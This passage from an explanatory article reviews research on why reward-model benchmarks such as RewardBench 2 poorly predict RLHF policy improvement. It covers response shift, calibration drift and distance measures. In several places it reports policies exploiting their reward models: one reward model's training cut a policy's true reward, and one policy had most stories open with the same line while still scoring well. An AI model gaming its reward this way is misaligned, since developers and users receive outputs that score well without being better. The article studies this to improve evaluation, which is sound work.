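Other errors do little harm. If a response wrongly gets a below-average score, training usually makes it less common, which only matters if the response was among the best. Errors on very rare responses also have little effect at first, but the guarantee Shang and colleagues prove for them weakens exponentially with training time.

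Some reward errors even help training. In one simulation, the best response had a true reward of 1 and a starting probability of 5% to 15%, while a middling response had a reward of 0.8 and a starting probability of 50%. With the true rewards, training stalled on the middling response. When the researchers wrongly scored that response at −1, the policy moved directly to the best one. Pairwise accuracy penalises helpful and harmful errors equally, so it could easily fail to predict how well a reward model trains a policy.

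### Seventeen reward models and one policy

Malik and colleagues tested this in June 2025 by training the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with each of 17 reward models. Tulu 3 8B SFT is an open language model that had learned from example answers but not yet from preferences. They trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on prompts from Tulu's own preference data. Before PPO training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests of ability. They also had each reward model choose the best of 16 responses from the policy before PPO training, on a partly different set of tests.

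| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy after PPO | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu base, trained on Tulu data or on Tulu and Skywork data | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Tulu base, trained on reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
| Tulu base, trained on Skywork data only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Llama Instruct base, trained on Tulu data or on both | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |

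A reward model's base is the language model it starts from before it learns to score. The Llama-based reward models had the highest scores on RewardBench 2, yet they improved the policy by only 1.5 points on average. The nine reward models in the first row improved it by 6.0 points, and the two that learned only from Skywork data improved it by about 3.7. Among the nine, a 19-point gap on RewardBench 2 made almost no difference to the trained policy.

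Runs with matching settings support the effect of the base model. With Tulu data alone, a Llama-based reward model produced a policy that scored 56.4, while two Tulu-based ones produced policies that scored 59.5 and 60.3. With both Tulu and Skywork data, policies scored 54.5 and 55.8 with Llama-based reward models and 60.4 with a Tulu-based one. The training data had a smaller effect. With a Tulu-based reward model trained only on Skywork data, the policy scored 58.5, 1.9 points lower than with both datasets. There were few runs, but most of these gaps exceed the 1.2-point spread among the nine reward models in the first row.

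Malik and colleagues attribute the weaker results with Skywork data to prompts that differ from those used in PPO. But the Skywork data also differ in their responses and labels, and contain only 80,000 comparisons, compared with 270,000 in Tulu's data. Tulu's data also include responses from the policy's own starting model. The weaker results may therefore reflect response shift as much as prompt shift, or just the smaller dataset.

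### Why best-of-n held up

Best-of-16 worked better with the three Llama-based reward models than with any of the others. It selects once from responses that the starting policy writes, and it can't make any response more than 16 times as common. PPO updates the policy repeatedly, so it can reach errors that hardly ever appear in 16 samples, and a reward model that ranks the starting policy's responses well can still lead to poor results in training.

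PPO also depends on the size of the scores, while best-of-n depends only on their order. If Llama-based reward models spread their scores more widely, the same penalty would restrain the policy less. Malik and colleagues repeated the Llama runs with a penalty weight of 0.0325 instead of 0.05, and the gap remained, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

The reward models trained only on Skywork data had lower best-of-n scores, at 49.2 and 50.0, than three Tulu-based models with the same learning rate but different training data, which scored 53.0 to 53.8. The Skywork-only models were therefore already worse at ranking the starting policy's responses, which may be enough to explain why they were also worse for PPO.

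### A mismatched base is not response shift

Response shift depends on the responses a reward model scores, not on the language model it was built from. If a Llama-based and a Tulu-based reward model are trained on the same Tulu data and then score responses from the same starting policy, the response shift is the same for both. The policies diverge only later, as each is trained against a different reward model.

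Malik and colleagues call the Llama-based reward models "off policy", which can make the two ideas sound alike. But the two bases, Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, come from the same pre-trained Llama model and differ only in their later training. The study also used only reward models with the policy's tokenizer (the tool that splits text into tokens), so it doesn't show what would happen with a base from an unrelated family.

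One possible cause is that reward models are biased towards their own base model's writing. Malik and colleagues had reward models score responses from eight language models to 977 prompts, and found that reward models built on a given base ranked that base's responses slightly higher than other reward models did. The bias persisted when they separated reward models by training data. At the start of PPO, it should mostly cancel, because every response comes from the same Tulu policy. But if some samples read more like Llama's writing, a Llama-based reward model may score them slightly higher, and training would compound that advantage. The researchers did not test whether this happened.

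### Accuracy on the training prompts

A developer might do better to measure a reward model's accuracy on the prompts used to train the policy than on a general benchmark. Shang and colleagues compared these two measures by training four small language models with each of 13 reward models, on prompts from UltraFeedback. They used a separate reward model, ArmoRM, as the "true" reward for judging the results, so these experiments measure agreement with ArmoRM, not with people.

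The table shows rank correlations between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement in the trained policy, calculated from the paper's detailed results. A perfect predictor would have a correlation of 1.

| Policy | Accuracy on UltraFeedback training prompts | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.2 | −0.9 |
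| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.3 | 0.2 |

RewardBench 2 was the worse predictor for all four policies, but accuracy on the training prompts was hardly useful either. With only 13 reward models, any correlation between about −0.55 and 0.55 could be due to chance. The correlation for OLMo falls outside that range. The two reward models with the lowest RewardBench 2 accuracy improved OLMo the most, and the one with the highest accuracy improved it the least.

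Shang and colleagues conclude that developers should evaluate reward models on prompts close to those used for training. The advice is sensible, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prompts. RewardBench 2 also has different responses, and the reward model has to pick one good response out of four instead of two. ArmoRM relabelled both sets, so the labelling rule stayed the same.

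Both sets also consist of fixed responses that the trained policy didn't write, so neither can reveal errors that only appear during training. A 1.8-billion-parameter reward model based on InternLM2 was 82.8% accurate on the training prompts. It gave OLMo the largest improvement of any reward model (0.281) but lowered Llama-3.2-1B's true reward by 1.945. A GPT judge preferred the trained Llama model's answers to the original's less than 1% of the time. RewardBench 2 would have been the better warning for Llama, since this reward model had the second-lowest accuracy on it. No single accuracy figure could have predicted both outcomes, because the same reward model produced both.

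The researchers then adjusted accuracy to fit their theory. Their version ignores a ranking mistake if the worse response scores below the policy's average, since training is unlikely to make that response more common. The adjusted accuracy usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4.

### Calibration on a changing policy

If a reward model's probabilities stayed reliable during training, a developer could at least tell when its scores become doubtful. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested whether a judge's probabilities stay reliable in mathematics, where every response can be checked against an answer key. Their judge is a language model with about 27 billion parameters and an added output layer that gives the probability that a final answer is correct. They calibrated it on 1,024 labelled answers from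 four other language models, then kept it fixed while using it to train Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps.

A comparison judge used the same language model without the added layer. Its probability came from how likely the model was to choose the option "correct" as its next token. Both judges had the same prompt and calibration data, and each was used to train a separate copy of the policy.

| | New judge | Comparison judge |
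|---|---|---|
| ECE on the calibration answers | 0.048 | 0.062 |
| ECE on the changing policy's answers | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Average reward minus true accuracy during training | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |

These figures are for confidence that a single answer is correct, so they aren't comparable with LeVine and colleagues' ECE for pairs. The two judges were similarly calibrated on the original answers, but the comparison judge's ECE more than doubled on the policy's answers. A judge that is well calibrated on other models' answers may therefore be poorly calibrated on a new policy's answers, although the first judge's calibration mostly carried over.

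Both judges were too cautious, whereas exploitation would make them overconfident. A change in how often answers are right could explain this. Only 36% of the calibration answers were correct, while Qwen3-1.7B could solve most of its training problems in at least half its attempts. Suppose the judge's scores for correct answers and for incorrect answers are distributed as before, but 70% of answers are now correct. An answer that the judge rates at 50% would then be right about 81% of the time.

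The reverse happened when Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the policy only on problems it usually failed. The judge's average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of answers were correct, and the ECE was 0.11. By the same calculation, an answer rated at 50% would be right only about 27% of the time. Selecting prompts this way damaged calibration more than changing the generator had.

The effect of changing the subject varied. With the calibration from mathematics, the judge's ECE was about 0.075 on general knowledge and on instruction following, 0.088 on graduate-level science and 0.142 on code. With a hundred labelled code answers, the ECE on code fell to 0.090. Moving from mathematics to code hurt this judge's calibration more than moving to a new policy did, although the code answers also differed in difficulty and in how they were checked.

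A low ECE does not rule out the errors that most affect a policy's training. If 1% of a policy's answers were wrong but rated 99% likely to be correct, they would add at most about 1 point to the ECE, yet training would strongly favour them. The stable gap between reward and accuracy is more reassuring. So is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted on the hard problems, which stayed at 9% to 10% throughout training.

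Training against the new judge raised the policy's accuracy on a standard mathematics test from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as training on the answer key (76.9%). Training against the comparison judge raised it to 75.5%, and the difference between the two judges is within the noise. The experiment used one small policy, one random seed and a much larger judge, so it shows that calibration can survive a short training run but leaves open whether it would survive a long one.

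### Distance from the training data

Developers might also try to detect reward model failure by measuring how far a policy's responses are from the reward model's training data. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) found that this distance did not track uncertainty, which they measured as the disagreement between the scores of three reward models they had trained on UltraFeedback. They prepared three versions of a Qwen3-14B policy, with a weak, medium or strong penalty for moving away from the starting model, and then trained each version against the three reward models.

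Responses from the policy with the strongest penalty were closest to the training data, at a distance of 0.163 compared with 0.175 for the weakest. But disagreement was higher for the strongest penalty, at 2.09 compared with 1.80. If distance were a good guide to uncertainty, disagreement would have been lower too.

This is weak evidence because there were only three settings, and three random numbers fall in a given order one time in six. The researchers measured distance before the final stage of training but disagreement during it. They also measured distance from the average of the training examples, and a response can be close to that average without resembling any single example. The prompts were new as well, because the policy was answering school mathematics problems and UltraFeedback consists mostly of general requests.

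Disagreement between reward models' scores can overstate uncertainty about which response is best. Only the gaps between scores affect rankings, so the scores from three reward models can differ on every response to a prompt and still produce the same ranking. Comparing the models' score gaps would measure this uncertainty better.

The paper's broader claim, that a cautious start makes later exploitation worse, is also weakly supported. Its measure of damage rose from 31.1 to 145.8 with the stronger penalty, but it counts only the moments when normalised reward exceeded normalised true performance, which were less than half of training. The paper suggests that a stronger penalty makes the policy's responses less varied, but its own proof shows the opposite.

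### Accurate judges that train worse policies

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied judges that write out which of two short stories is better. Some reasoned before giving a verdict and others answered immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories at every size. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained by the judge that answered immediately reached a higher peak, according to a larger reference judge. The average lead was 126 Elo points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about two thirds of comparisons.

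More training could also make a judge less useful for training policies. One reasoning judge produced a better policy when it was 79.2% accurate than after further training had raised its accuracy to 82.3%.

Response shift is a plausible cause. The judges were trained on human-written stories and then compared stories by a language model that kept changing, while the prompts came from much the same source throughout. Policies trained by reasoning judges also lost more of their gains by the end of training, 130 Elo points on average compared with 60. If reasoning judges are less accurate on unfamiliar stories, that would explain both results.

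But Raychev and colleagues don't claim to have shown this, and their design can't show it. The two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as in whether they reasoned. The reference judge is itself a language model trained on human-written stories, so its verdicts may also become less reliable as the policy changes. Like the judges that don't reason, it answers immediately, so it may share their preferences. A different language model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy and preferred the story from the immediate-answer side in 42, about half.

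The stories give some reason to doubt that the winning policies are better. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best policy trained against an immediate-answer judge began with the same line. The reference judge still rated that policy highly, although a person reading many of its stories might not. To find out whether response shift caused the reversal, people would need to label pairs of stories from early and late in training. Response shift would be a much more convincing explanation if the reasoning judges lost more accuracy on the late pairs than the other judges did, after allowing for how close the stories in each pair were in quality.
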